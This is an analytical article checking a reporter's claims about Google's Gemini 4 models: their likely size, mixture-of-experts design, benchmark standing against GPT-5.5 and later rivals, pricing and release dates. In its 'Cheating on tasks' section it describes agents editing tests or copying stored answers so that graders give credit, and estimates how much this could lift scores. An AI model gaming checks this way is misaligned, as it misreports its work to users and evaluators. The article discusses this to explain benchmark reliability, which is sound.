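A model's total parameter count determines how much memory it takes up. The router may pick any expert for the next token, so all of them have to be loaded. Sebastian Raschka points this out in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* about the 26B model, whose practical attraction is that it needs less computation per token. The version in NVIDIA's *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT* (2026) is a 48.1-gigabyte download, or close to two bytes for each of its 25.2 billion parameters. At two bytes each, 3 trillion parameters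 would take up 6 terabytes, which a company would have to spread over dozens of chips.

That is a serious problem for someone running a model at home, but less so for Google, because a data centre processes many users' tokens together and different tokens go to different experts. If tokens spread evenly and at random over Gemma's 128 experts, the chance that a batch of 100 tokens leaves a given expert unused is (120/128)^100, or about 0.2%. A company with enough traffic can therefore keep nearly all the experts in use, and its cost per token depends much more on the number of active parameters than on the total. Google DeepMind says the 26B model runs almost as fast as a model with 4 billion parameters.

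The cost of an answer also depends on how many tokens the model writes. Gemini models since 2.5 can "think", or write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which can take tens of thousands of tokens. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports in *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* that the model, on its high setting, wrote 110 million tokens to complete the firm's set of benchmarks, a third more than the median of 82 million for comparable models. Users pay for those extra tokens whatever the model's size.

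The total is not a reliable guide to ability either. A Google chart plots Elo scores, on a chess-style scale like Arena's, against total size. The 26B Gemma model scores 1442, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, more than four times as large, scores 1354. On such a scale, an 88-point lead means winning about 62% of the time. Google chose the chart to advertise small models, so they would be expected to look good on it. But both models are mixtures of experts, and gpt-oss-120b has about 5 billion active parameters, so by that count they are nearly the same size.

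The active count alone is not enough either. Gemma 4 also comes in a dense version with 12 billion parameters, all of them active, which is three times as many as the 26B model uses. The 26B model still scores higher on most of the tests in Google's table, including MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of academic knowledge and reasoning, where it gets 82.6% to the 12B model's 77.2%. Its inactive experts therefore evidently add something. A dense 31B version beats both, narrowly on MMLU-Pro but by much more on a test of finding details in very long texts, where it scores 66.4% to the 26B model's 44.1%.

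Researchers who try to predict a model's quality therefore treat total and active parameter counts as separate inputs. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) draws on hundreds of small training runs that varied active parameters, total parameters and training tokens separately. One group of runs kept the model at 30 million active parameters out of 340 million, and varied the training text from 10 billion to 50 billion tokens and the number of active experts from one to sixteen. Neither parameter count can explain differences in quality within that group.

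Training methods also affect how capable a model of a given size is. Google trains its smaller Gemini models by distillation, which can make a model much better than its size would suggest. In distillation, a small model learns to copy a larger one. At each point in the text, the larger model gives probabilities for the next token, and the small model learns from those as well as from the token that actually followed.

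Even the total parameter count can be ambiguous. The model card for E2B, the smallest Gemma 4 model, lists 5.1 billion parameters and 2.3 billion "effective" parameters. *Gemma 4* (jianyuh, 2026) traces much of the difference to a lookup table with 262,144 × 256 × 35 entries, or about 2.3 billion numbers. The model looks up only a few rows, so a phone can keep the table in slow storage. An article could accurately report either count as the model's size.

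A better measure of a base model is its pre-training loss, which shows how well it predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's loss figures on 22 November 2026. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December with his own company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan writes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model is after pre-training. Neither company's figures cover any Gemini model, so they don't show how much better the Gemini 4 base model is than its predecessors.

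### "Selective Activation" was not new

Horsey presented "Selective Activation" as a way to avoid wasting computing power, but Google had already described something very similar for two earlier generations of Gemini. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, Google, 2025) describes the 2.5 models as sparse mixtures of experts, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025) uses almost the same words about Gemini 3 Pro. Both documents explain that this design separates a model's total capacity from the computation and cost of each token, which is the benefit Horsey attributed to Gemini 4.

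The technique is much older. Noam Shazeer and six colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean, described a layer of this kind in *Outrageously large neural networks* in 2017, and Google cites their paper in both documents.

Horsey may instead have meant thinking when he wrote of allocating computing power as the model answers, since a model that thinks longer about hard questions uses more computation on them. Google also had this in 2025 with Gemini 2.5, which automatically adjusted how long it thought and let developers set a limit, called the "thinking budget".

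The most newsworthy reading would be that Gemini 4 uses more experts for difficult tokens and fewer for easy ones. In the Gemma design, every token gets eight experts regardless of difficulty. Researchers have published alternatives. AdaMoE, for example, which is cited in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), adds empty experts that do nothing, so that some tokens can use fewer real ones. Google may have put something similar into Gemini 4, but Horsey's description is too vague to support this reading over others, and anyone who had read the Gemini 3 Pro card could have written it.

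So the claim was probably true, in that Gemini 4 was very likely to be a mixture of experts like its predecessors. It was wrong only in presenting this design as new to Gemini 4.

### What Google has disclosed about size

In its documents on large Gemini models, Google names the type of design but gives no figures for it. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* says the model is a sparse mixture of experts, Google trained it on its own TPU chips, and it is not a modified version of an earlier model. The card doesn't give the total or active parameters, the number of experts, or the number of training tokens. Without those figures, we can't apply either rule of thumb.

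The Gemini 2.5 report gives more detail about hardware. Google trained that family on multiple "pods" of 8,960 TPU v5p chips, spread over more than one data centre. Each chip can perform at most about 459 trillion operations per second. If one pod averaged 40% of its maximum speed for 100 days, it would perform about 1.4 × 10^25 operations. The speed and duration are assumptions, and Google didn't give the number of pods. Two pods running for 50 days would give the same total, and six pods running for 150 days would give nine times as much. Even an exact total would reveal only the product of active parameters and training tokens, and a small model trained on a lot of text can have the same product as a large model trained on less.

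Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (July 2026), the newest large-model card at the time of Horsey's article, is no more informative. It says that the model is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash and refers readers to the earlier card for the architecture.

Gemini 4 Argon also has a model card, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists as updated on 13 October, the day the model became generally available. If it follows the pattern of the 3 Pro card, it confirms the type of design but not the "multi-trillion" parameter count. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is much longer, but Google organised it around risks such as misuse and loss of control, so it is unlikely to give a parameter count.

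Pichai's July remark about "much larger base models" is the most direct official statement about Gemini 4's size, but he did not say whether "larger" referred to total parameters, active parameters or both. Google could have doubled the number of experts and kept the same number active per token, which would nearly double the total parameters and leave the computation per token almost unchanged. 9to5Google quoted him as saying that the company was applying "a lot of our compute and effort" to reaching the frontier. That suggests an expensive training run, but the expense could come from more training tokens or more reinforcement learning as easily as from a larger model.

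### How outsiders estimate a model's size

When a company does not publish a model's size, outsiders try to infer it from what they can observe. Few of the usual methods worked for Gemini 4 before its release. Outsiders have had more evidence since Argon came out, but the margin of error is still very large.

If Google charges at least what the computation costs, a model's price sets an upper limit on its active parameters. Argon costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. Suppose Google pays the equivalent of $2 an hour for a chip that can perform 10^15 operations per second, and uses 30% of that speed. Ten dollars then pays for 5.4 × 10^18 operations, enough to write a million tokens with 2.7 trillion active parameters. If the chip costs $3 an hour and Google uses only 10% of its speed, the limit falls to 0.6 trillion. Neither set of assumptions is absurd, yet the limits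 differ by a factor of 4.5. The real number could be far below either limit if Google makes a good profit, and this method can't estimate the total number of parameters.

Price may be a poor guide to size even within one company, where hardware and profit margins should be similar across models. Argon costs only a third more than Gemini 3.6 Flash, for both input and output tokens. If price followed size, Argon would be only a little larger than a model that Google sells as small and cheap, which is hard to reconcile with Pichai's statement. Google may have accepted a smaller profit on Argon, found cheaper ways to run it, or kept the share of active parameters low, but outsiders can't tell which from the price list alone.

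**Speed.** More active parameters mean more work per token, so a larger model should be slower on the same hardware. But outsiders don't know the hardware or how many users share it, and both can greatly affect speed. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog on language models, reported two examples from the summer of 2025. Moonshot offered a hosted version of Kimi K2 that wrote 40 tokens a second instead of 10, and described it as the same model. An estimate of its size based on speed would have fallen to a quarter of the earlier figure. On the same day, the chip company Cerebras advertised Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion parameters, at 2,000 tokens a second. That is 50 times as fast as the faster Kimi, although Qwen3-Coder has about half as many parameters in total and slightly more active ones.

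Outsiders can estimate a closed model's size by testing its knowledge. A model has to store facts in its parameters, so larger models tend to know more obscure ones. The tester gives the same questions to the closed model and to open models of known size, fits a line relating the open models' scores to their sizes, and uses it to estimate the closed model's size from its score. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts that are idle for a given token still store facts, so this method should reflect total parameter count better than price and speed do.

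The method works reasonably well within one family. On MMLU-Pro, the five Gemma 4 models score 60.0%, 69.4%, 77.2%, 82.6% and 85.2%, in order of total size. It can fail badly between generations. The older Gemma 3 27B scores 67.6%, which would place it between the two smallest Gemma 4 models, with 5.1 and 8 billion parameters, at less than a third of its true size. Part of the gap arises because Google ran the older model without thinking, and MMLU-Pro tests reasoning as well as memory. A quiz on obscure facts alone would probably give a better estimate. But changes in training data and methods would still affect the result, and outsiders usually don't know about those changes in a closed model.

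The simplest way to estimate the size of a leading company's flagship model is to assume it is at least as big as the largest models whose size is public. Kimi K2, an open model, had already reached a trillion parameters in the summer of 2025. It was reasonable to expect Google, with far more computing power, to exceed that a year later, so "multi-trillion" was a plausible guess.

Artificial Analysis avoids the problem when it chooses which models to compare. It groups open models by parameter count, with all those above 150 billion in a single "large" class, and closed models such as Argon by price.

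In December 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates of training compute, though not of parameter counts. Kaplan stated that public estimates for Claude models, Anthropic's equivalent of Gemini, had typically been too high, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, made the same point on X and added that many of the models were well below that number, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported in Chinese. The figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that cites a later clarification on X.

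"Most" leaves room for exceptions. In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic also didn't publish a figure for each model, so we can't calculate how far off any particular estimate was. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, so someone who assumes that a much stronger model simply used more computation will tend to guess too high. The same reasoning could also inflate guesses about parameters.

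None of this rules out a multi-trillion-parameter Gemini 4, or even a Claude of that size. The example with 3 trillion parameters and 5% active needs 2.7 × 10^25 operations, well under Anthropic's line. With 10^26 operations, training on 30 trillion tokens allows about 560 billion active parameters, and training on 100 trillion tokens allows about 170 billion. A model with either number of active parameters could have several trillion in total.

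The figures also matter for regulation. Anthropic's statement worried backslashN because many proposals for international AI agreements rely on monitoring large amounts of computing power, and a frontier model that needs less of it is easier to train unnoticed. A rule based on total parameters would be no better, since a developer could change the total a great deal by adding or removing idle experts, with almost no change in computation.

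## What it means to rival GPT-5.5

Horsey's article also claimed that Gemini 4 would rival GPT-5.5. That turned out to be true, and if anything understated. On the same version of an independent test, Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 and GPT-5.5 scored 38. But GPT-5.5 was five months old when Google announced Argon, and OpenAI had already replaced it when Horsey's article came out.

Two models are commercial rivals if they compete for the same customers, however good either one is. A company may also call its model a rival because it matches another on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring models) that the company picked. Matching the other model on tests that an outsider chose and ran is harder. Horsey didn't explain which kind of rival he meant. He was almost certainly right in the commercial sense, because Google and OpenAI sell to the same developers, businesses and subscribers.

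### GPT-5.5 and its successors

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 for ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. *Introducing GPT-5.5* promoted the model as more intelligent and more efficient, with "fewer tokens and fewer retries". Artificial Analysis (2026) put it first on its Intelligence Index, three points ahead of the best models from Anthropic and Google. GPT-5.5 had the highest score for factual accuracy the firm had recorded, but it made things up more often than the best models. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it on three of the firm's main tests, so Google arguably already had a rival when GPT-5.5 came out.

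GPT-5.5 stayed in first place for less than seven weeks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 overtook it on 9 June, and by 10 July OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 60 points on 17 July, GPT-5.6 Sol at 59, Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 57 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 56. GPT-5.5 had 55, the same as Terra, the middle version of GPT-5.6.

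When Horsey named GPT-5.5 as the model to beat, at least four models were ahead of it, including one from OpenAI. His other choice, Claude Fable 5, was a much better comparison.

### Argon's score against GPT-5.5's

The Artificial Analysis index is a weighted average of many tests:

index = Σ wᵢ sᵢ

Here sᵢ is a model's score on test i, from 0 to 100, and wᵢ is the weight of that test. The weights add up to 1. Version 4.3.2, in use when Google announced Argon, had ten tests covering areas including office work, coding, physics, long documents and obscure facts. The tests were mostly in English and mostly text.

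Artificial Analysis gave Argon 53 on that version, and its *GPT-5.5 (Xhigh)* lists the OpenAI model at 38. The firm ran both models at their highest reasoning setting, so the 15-point gap does not come from running one at a lower setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30, so GPT-5.5 was closer to Google's old model than to its new one. Argon had also passed Claude Fable 5, which scored 50 on the slightly earlier version 4.3.

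Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.3.2 with version 5.0 on 27 October, and GPT-5.5 has no overall score on the new version. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.5* page lists the model as deprecated and recommends GPT-5.6 Sol instead.

One part of version 5.0, AA-Briefcase, still allows a rough comparison. It tests models on office projects that would take people several weeks, using thousands of source files. Artificial Analysis scores the results on a chess-style scale, with GPT-5.5 at medium effort set to 1000. Argon scored 1483. On an ordinary chess scale, a lead of 483 points means winning about 94% of the time. That figure is only approximate here, because the firm mixes direct comparisons with pass-or-fail checks. GPT-5.5 would also have done better at a higher effort setting, and it is one of three models that grade the pass-or-fail checks.

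### Why scores from different versions don't compare

The published scores come from different versions of the index, which became much harder after GPT-5.5 scored 60 in April. Argon scored 50 in late October, and Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's next and stronger model, scored 59. Someone who compared these scores without checking the versions would wrongly conclude that Google spent half a year failing to catch up with GPT-5.5.

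Gemini 3.1 Pro shows this best because it was scored on the index through several revisions. It scored 57 on version 4.0, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 of the index on 16 June, the same model scored 46. The firm replaced three tests with harder versions and gave more weight to agentic tasks. It also dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, because the best models all did about equally well on it.

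GPT-5.5 lost only 5 points in that revision, from 60 to 55, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 11. The gap between them grew from 3 points to 9. So it isn't possible to convert old scores to new ones by subtracting a fixed amount, as this table shows:

| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Versions 4.3 and 4.3.2 | Version 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 46 | 30 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 | 38 | – |
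| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 59 | 47 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 60 | 50 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 53 | 49 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 53 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | – | 53 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | – | – | 59 |

Versions 4.3 and 4.3.2 share a column because they use the same ten tests. The firm changed the AI judges and the rating scales for two of those tests between the versions, but GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on both versions. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53 in September. On version 5.0, their scores spanned eight points, and one had risen.

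Artificial Analysis (2026) had changed most of the index by then, and the tests that carried over unchanged make up only 35% of version 5.0. Two new tests, on coding and scientific research, count for 15% each. Argon trails GPT-6 Astra by 10.4 percentage points on the science test, Terminal-Bench-Science, and this accounts for about 1.6 of the 7 points between them on the index. The firm also dropped its own test of reasoning over long documents, a skill that is probably one of Argon's strengths.

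Cost figures have the same problem. GPT-5.5 cost $0.99 per task on version 4.1 and $2.63 on version 4.3.2, because the mix of tasks and how they were run had changed.

Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index with version 5.0 to track progress over longer periods. Globaia, a non-profit that makes data visualisations, stopped using the Intelligence Index for its chart of the AI race because version 5 re-scored only the newest models. It switched to an index from the research group Epoch AI, which estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models tested on several of them. Those shared results link the benchmarks, so two models can be placed on one scale even if they were tested on different ones. However, Epoch AI refits the whole scale as new results come in, so old scores can shift by a few points.

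### How the frontier moved from July to November

Pichai's stated aim in July was to match the frontier at the time of Gemini 4's release. This was a moving target. The table lists the leaders on the Artificial Analysis index:

| Date in 2026 | Version | Leading models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5 (60), GPT-5.6 Sol (59), Kimi K3 (57) |
| 6 August | 4.1.1 | Claude Opus 5 (63) |
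| Early September | 4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (both 53) |
| 27 October | 5.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 (58), GPT-6 Astra (57), GPT-6.1 Sol (55) |
| 28 October | 5.0 | Gemini 4 Carbon (59), Claude Opus 5.5 (58) |
| Mid-November | 5.0.1 | Claude Fable 5.2, then Gemini 4 Carbon |
| 18 November | 5.0.1 | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon (61) |

The fall from 63 to 53 between August and September again reflects harder tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first, with 63, on 6 August and gave it 51 a month later.

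On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh among AI companies, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot and Z.AI. Google moved into the top three four weeks later with Argon. Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, noted that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had come out within days of Argon.

Whether Argon met Pichai's aim depends on the version. On the version in use at the time, Argon tied with GPT-6 Astra, which had shared the lead at the start of the month, so Google could reasonably say it had caught up. On version 5.0, Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places and Argon came sixth, five points below third place. Carbon reached the frontier by either standard, since Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) placed it above every other model on version 5.0. By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 had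 overtaken it.

Constantin (2026) reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that Neon, which Google released on 18 November, scored 61 and took third place. That was one point more than Carbon, whose score had risen from 59 to 60, presumably because Artificial Analysis had regraded a physics test. In late November the top three were, in order, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Neon.

### Google's table and who ran the tests

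Google DeepMind publishes a table of 17 tests that compares Carbon and Argon with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-5.5 isn't in it. These are the results on the two composite indices and in coding, computer use, long documents and cybersecurity:

| Test | Area | Who ran it | Carbon | Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
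| Artificial Analysis index v5.0 | Composite | Artificial Analysis | 59 | 50 | 57 | 58 | 49 |
| Vals Index v2.2 | Composite | Vals AI | 70.4% | 69.2% | 65.0% | 70.2% | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | Artificial Analysis | 65.2% | 57.1% | 59.1% | 59.6% | 52.0% |
| FrontierSWE 2 | Coding | Not stated | 61.2% | 55.0% | 65.5% | 62.3% | 56.3% |
| OSWorld-2.1, offline subset | Computer use | Not stated | 81.5% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 87.2% | 76.8% |
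| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Computer use | Not stated | 77.4% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 71.6% | – |
| GraphWalks, 256,000 to 1 million tokens | Long documents | Not stated | 96.2% | 84.2% | 71.8% | 66.8% | 65.0% |
| CWE-bench | Cybersecurity | Not stated | 71.0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 67.0% | 58.0% |
| ExploitGym | Cybersecurity | Not stated | 54.8% | 42.0% | 42.4% | 34.5% | – |

Carbon has the best score on 14 of the 17 tests. Argon beats GPT-6 Astra on six, ties it on one, loses on nine and has no score on the remaining one.

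The independent rows deserve the most trust, but they rank Argon and GPT-6 Astra in opposite orders. Argon trails by 7 points on the Artificial Analysis index but leads by 4.2 on the Vals Index, which Vals AI builds from professional work in fields such as finance, law and coding. Neither company has an obvious reason to favour Google, and their different choices of task were enough to reverse the order, so a bank and a physics laboratory could each follow a reputable index and buy different models.

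Google had more freedom with the rest of the table, choosing which tests to include and which part of a test to report, such as the offline portion of OSWorld, in which a model operates a desktop computer. In GraphWalks, a model gets a very long list of links between points and must find which points can be reached in a set number of steps. Google reports results only for the longest inputs, where Carbon's lead of 24 percentage points over GPT-6 Astra is the largest in the table. I don't doubt the number, but the gap would probably have been smaller on shorter inputs, which most good models can handle.

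Argon looked better in the table that Google published at its October launch. *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an audit by the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, counted 19 rows, of which Argon led 13 outright, tied one and lost five. Google had run Argon's side of ten of these tests itself. An outsider had checked only one of the headline claims, a lead on the Vals Index, and found Argon 1.9 points ahead of a model that Google had left off the chart. In the later table, leaving Carbon aside, Argon leads all the listed rivals on only 5 of the 16 tests it was run on. Google had changed the selection of tests, and by then it had a stronger model to advertise. The later table omits Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, on which Schenck thought Argon had its clearest win in September.

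Many of the differences are also too small to mean much. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 three times, for a total of 198 attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 got 118 right, GPT-6 Astra 117 and Argon 113. Another run could easily put those three in a different order. Carbon's 129 is a more convincing lead, but with only 66 separate tasks, it could also be due to chance.

### Effort, tools and price

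A higher reasoning setting usually scores better but costs more and takes longer. GPT-5.5 has five settings. Users wait an average of about 39 seconds for an answer to begin at the highest setting, and less than two seconds with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.5's score of 38 applies only to the highest setting.

Neon scored 61 at "xhigh", the highest of its four settings, but its default is "high". Carbon scored 60 at "high". Someone who switches from Carbon to Neon and keeps the default setting may therefore not get the extra point. Rankings also depend on whether each setting counts as a separate model. In mid-November, the first three entries on Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* page were Claude Fable 5.2 at three settings. Carbon was fourth on that list, but second if each model is counted once.

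A model's scores also depend on the software around it, which passes the model its instructions, runs its commands and returns the results. For its main index, Artificial Analysis runs every model through Terminal-Bench 4.0 in the same simple program, and Carbon comes first in Google's table. For its separate Coding Agent Index, the firm uses coding tools such as Google's Antigravity and Anthropic's Claude Code. Carbon came second on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in that index and second overall, with 59 points to Claude Opus 5.5's 62. Artificial Analysis said Google had historically done poorly in this area. GPT-5.5 scored 76 in July, but on an older version of the Coding Agent Index, so that score isn't evidence that it codes better than Carbon.

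Price can reverse a ranking too. At launch, Argon cost $1.99 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra, which had the same score. But Google was selling Argon at half price. At the standard price it would cost $3.98 per task, about 20% more than GPT-6 Astra, because it generates an average of 62,000 tokens per task, compared with 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.1 Sol scored one point lower than both but cost only about $0.74 per task, so a customer with thousands of routine jobs would probably have picked it.

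The discount also changes what outsiders can infer about Argon's size from its price. Argon costs only a third more than Gemini 3.6 Flash at the discounted price but about 2.7 times as much at the standard price, which better fits Pichai's talk of a much larger base model.

Neon and Carbon had a similar reversal in cost. Artificial Analysis put Neon at $6.44 per task and Carbon at $7.76, at standard prices. But Google sold Carbon at half price until 30 November, so a task on Carbon actually cost about $3.90. Neon was faster throughout, at about 110 tokens per second compared with Carbon's 57.

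### Cheating on tasks

A benchmark score measures ability only if the model did the task. An agent told to make a program pass its tests may instead edit the tests or copy a stored answer. If the grader checks only the final result, the agent still gets credit.

Suppose, for example, that a model cheats in 5% of its 198 attempts at Terminal-Bench 4.0, and that this turns a failure into an undetected pass every time. The model would gain about 10 passes. That would lift Argon from 113 passes to about 123, above both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

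The effect on the index would be much smaller, because Terminal-Bench 4.0 counts for only 10% of it. Five extra percentage points on that test add half a point to the index, which is less than Neon's lead over Carbon. A model would have to cheat on several of the nine tests to gain more than about a point.

Artificial Analysis has some protection against this. AutomationBench-AA, which tests models on tasks across business software, gives no credit for a task if the model breaks a rule while doing it. In AA-Briefcase, the model has no internet access. Tests with private questions or hidden answers now make up 60% of the index. This makes it harder for a company to train on the questions, but it does not stop an agent from tampering with a task while working on it.

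### The July impressions and the measured results

Horsey reported that the model being tested in July was good at 3D scenes and vector graphics but weaker than GPT-5.5 at reasoning. In the finished Gemini 4 models, reasoning is among the strengths. Artificial Analysis attributes Carbon's first place to its performance on complex reasoning, knowledge and scientific tasks. Carbon led on Terminal-Bench-Science and on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions, half of which test reasoning. Argon scored 76% on RiemannBench, a mathematics test, the highest of the five models in Google's table.

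The weaker areas were coding and office work. Argon came last of the five on FrontierSWE 2, which fits Pichai's admission about coding much better than Horsey's remark about reasoning. On AA-Briefcase, Carbon scored 1609 but was behind Grok 4.7, Meta's Muse Wonder and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The claim about graphics is harder to check, because none of the 17 tests in Google's table requires a model to draw. Argon does well on Chartography and Blueprint-Bench 2, but Google lists these under understanding images. Artificial Analysis rates interactive 3D scenes and videos made with code separately from its main index. Its only judge for the videos is Gemini 4 Argon, so a high rating for a Gemini model there would need confirmation from another judge. Google also quotes a customer that turns video into 3D scenes and found Gemini better than every other model it tried, but companies choose favorable testimonials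 to publish.

AA-Briefcase rates analysis and presentation separately, and its ratings don't suggest that Argon is especially good at visuals. Carbon scored 1671 for analysis and 1598 for presentation, which were gains of 120 and 293 points over Argon, so Argon scored about 1551 and 1305. Horsey's sources may still have been right about the pictures, because laying out a business report is a different skill from drawing a pelican in code. Their verdict on reasoning is hard to reconcile with any of these results, which adds a little to the doubt that they were testing Gemini 4 at all.

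## When Gemini 4 was released, and what counts as a release

The August date in Horsey's headline is easier to check than his claims about size or quality. "Launch" can mean several things, but neither of the two dates that could reasonably count as Gemini 4's release is in August. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, gave selected cyber defenders access at the same time, and made the model generally available to customers on 13 October. Artificial Analysis listed Argon as "Released September 2026" on a page that also marked it "Not publicly available", whereas ModelIndex.ai's *Gemini 4 Argon API Pricing & Speed* gives the release date as 13 October.

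### From pre-training to a public product

A company takes a model through roughly seven stages before the public can use it: pre-training, post-training, evaluation, preparation for serving, partner testing, limited release and general availability. The stages overlap, and the company can return the model to an earlier one after a bad result.

Pre-training uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. Some chips will fail, and each failure may force engineers to restart from the last saved checkpoint. Sometimes the model's prediction error stops falling or suddenly jumps, and they have to return to an earlier checkpoint or change the training data. Other projects also compete for the hardware, but Gemini 4 was probably not short of chips. Pichai told analysts in July that Google's first priority in allocating its TPU chips was "what we need to compete at the frontier", according to 9to5Google.

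In post-training, engineers usually start with examples of good answers and then move on to reinforcement learning. A model can learn to score well without doing the tasks properly, or get better at coding and worse at something else. It is also hard to know when to stop, because another round might always help. Gemini 3.5 Pro may have stalled at this stage, if the Wall Street Journal was right that Google discarded candidates for barely improving on Flash.

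Evaluation runs alongside training and continues after it. In a statement to Fortune (2025), a Google DeepMind spokesperson distinguished development evaluations from assurance evaluations. Broadly, the team building a model runs development evaluations to guide its work, and a separate group runs assurance evaluations to inform the release decision. A worrying result leads to more post-training or new safeguards. Dragan and Popa (2026) described this work for Argon in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, on the day the model became generally available.

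Preparing a model for serving means turning a finished set of parameters into a service that thousands of companies can use at once. Engineers divide the model among many chips, often store its numbers less precisely to save memory, and set usage limits. A shortage of capacity can delay a launch at this stage, and Google seems to have been short of it that autumn. On 18 September Google restricted the Gemini 2.5 models on its API, the interface through which developers' programs use Gemini, to people who had used them before. Google said it did this to keep "sufficient capacity". By 8 October it was also redirecting requests for 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash to newer versions. Google therefore had fewer models to keep running when Argon opened five days later, although it did not give Argon as the reason.

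Even so, on 15 October ModelIndex.ai showed 82.6% uptime for Argon through AI Studio, Google's site for developers, compared with 99.4% through its main cloud service. The AI Studio figure covers two days at most, but it suggests the service was under strain.

In partner testing, selected companies try the model privately on their own work and report failures that benchmarks miss. A model can reach this stage and never be released. Gemini 3.5 Pro was with partners in July and had not been released by early December. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* for 1 September mention a video feature that works with "Gemini 3.5 Pro and later models", but Google's API changelog for the same day lists the feature for three models, all of them Flash or Flash-Lite.

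A limited release also goes to a chosen group, but the company does it openly. This lets the company see how people use and misuse the model before many more get access. If the model is good at finding security flaws, a limited release also gives defenders time to fix them before attackers can use it. General availability comes last, when any eligible customer can use the model.

### The dated record

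Google first mentioned Gemini 4 on 21 July, in the post announcing that pre-training had started. Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026) called the mention a tease, which seems right, since the model did not exist yet.

On 23 September Kavukcuoglu, by then the head of DeepMind, said at a conference that the release was near, according to The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*. A week later Kavukcuoglu announced Argon on Google's blog, and 13 days after that opened it to "developers, enterprises, scientists, and consumers".

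Google's API changelog and cloud release notes both give 13 October as the date Argon became generally available. The changelog has no Gemini 4 entry for August or September. It also lists public previews, so even a trial version open to any developer should have appeared there.

Google released Carbon in much the same way. It announced the model on 28 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). 石井 (2026), in *Google、最先端AIモデル「Gemini 4 Carbon」発表*, reported that some cyber defence specialists got it first and that wider access would follow through Google's Fairwind Program for trusted partners. Google opened it to everyone else on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*), again 13 days after the announcement, so it may have settled on about two weeks as a head start for defenders.

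For December, Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* reproduces Google's own changelog entries. The full sequence is:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Where Google recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Google announces that pre-training has started | Blog |
| 23 September | Kavukcuoglu says that the release is near | Spoken at a conference |
| 30 September | Google announces Argon, with access for selected cyber defenders | Blog |
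| 13 October | Argon becomes generally available | Blog, API changelog, cloud release notes |
| 28 October | Google announces Carbon, with access for selected cyber defenders | Blog |
| 10 November | Carbon becomes generally available | Blog, API changelog, cloud release notes |
| 12 November | Hydrogen becomes generally available | API changelog, cloud release notes |
| 18 November | Neon becomes generally available | API changelog, cloud release notes |
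| 1 December | Google deprecates Argon | API changelog |
| 2 December | Google releases two audio models, Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate | API changelog |

### Whether any meaning of "release" fits August

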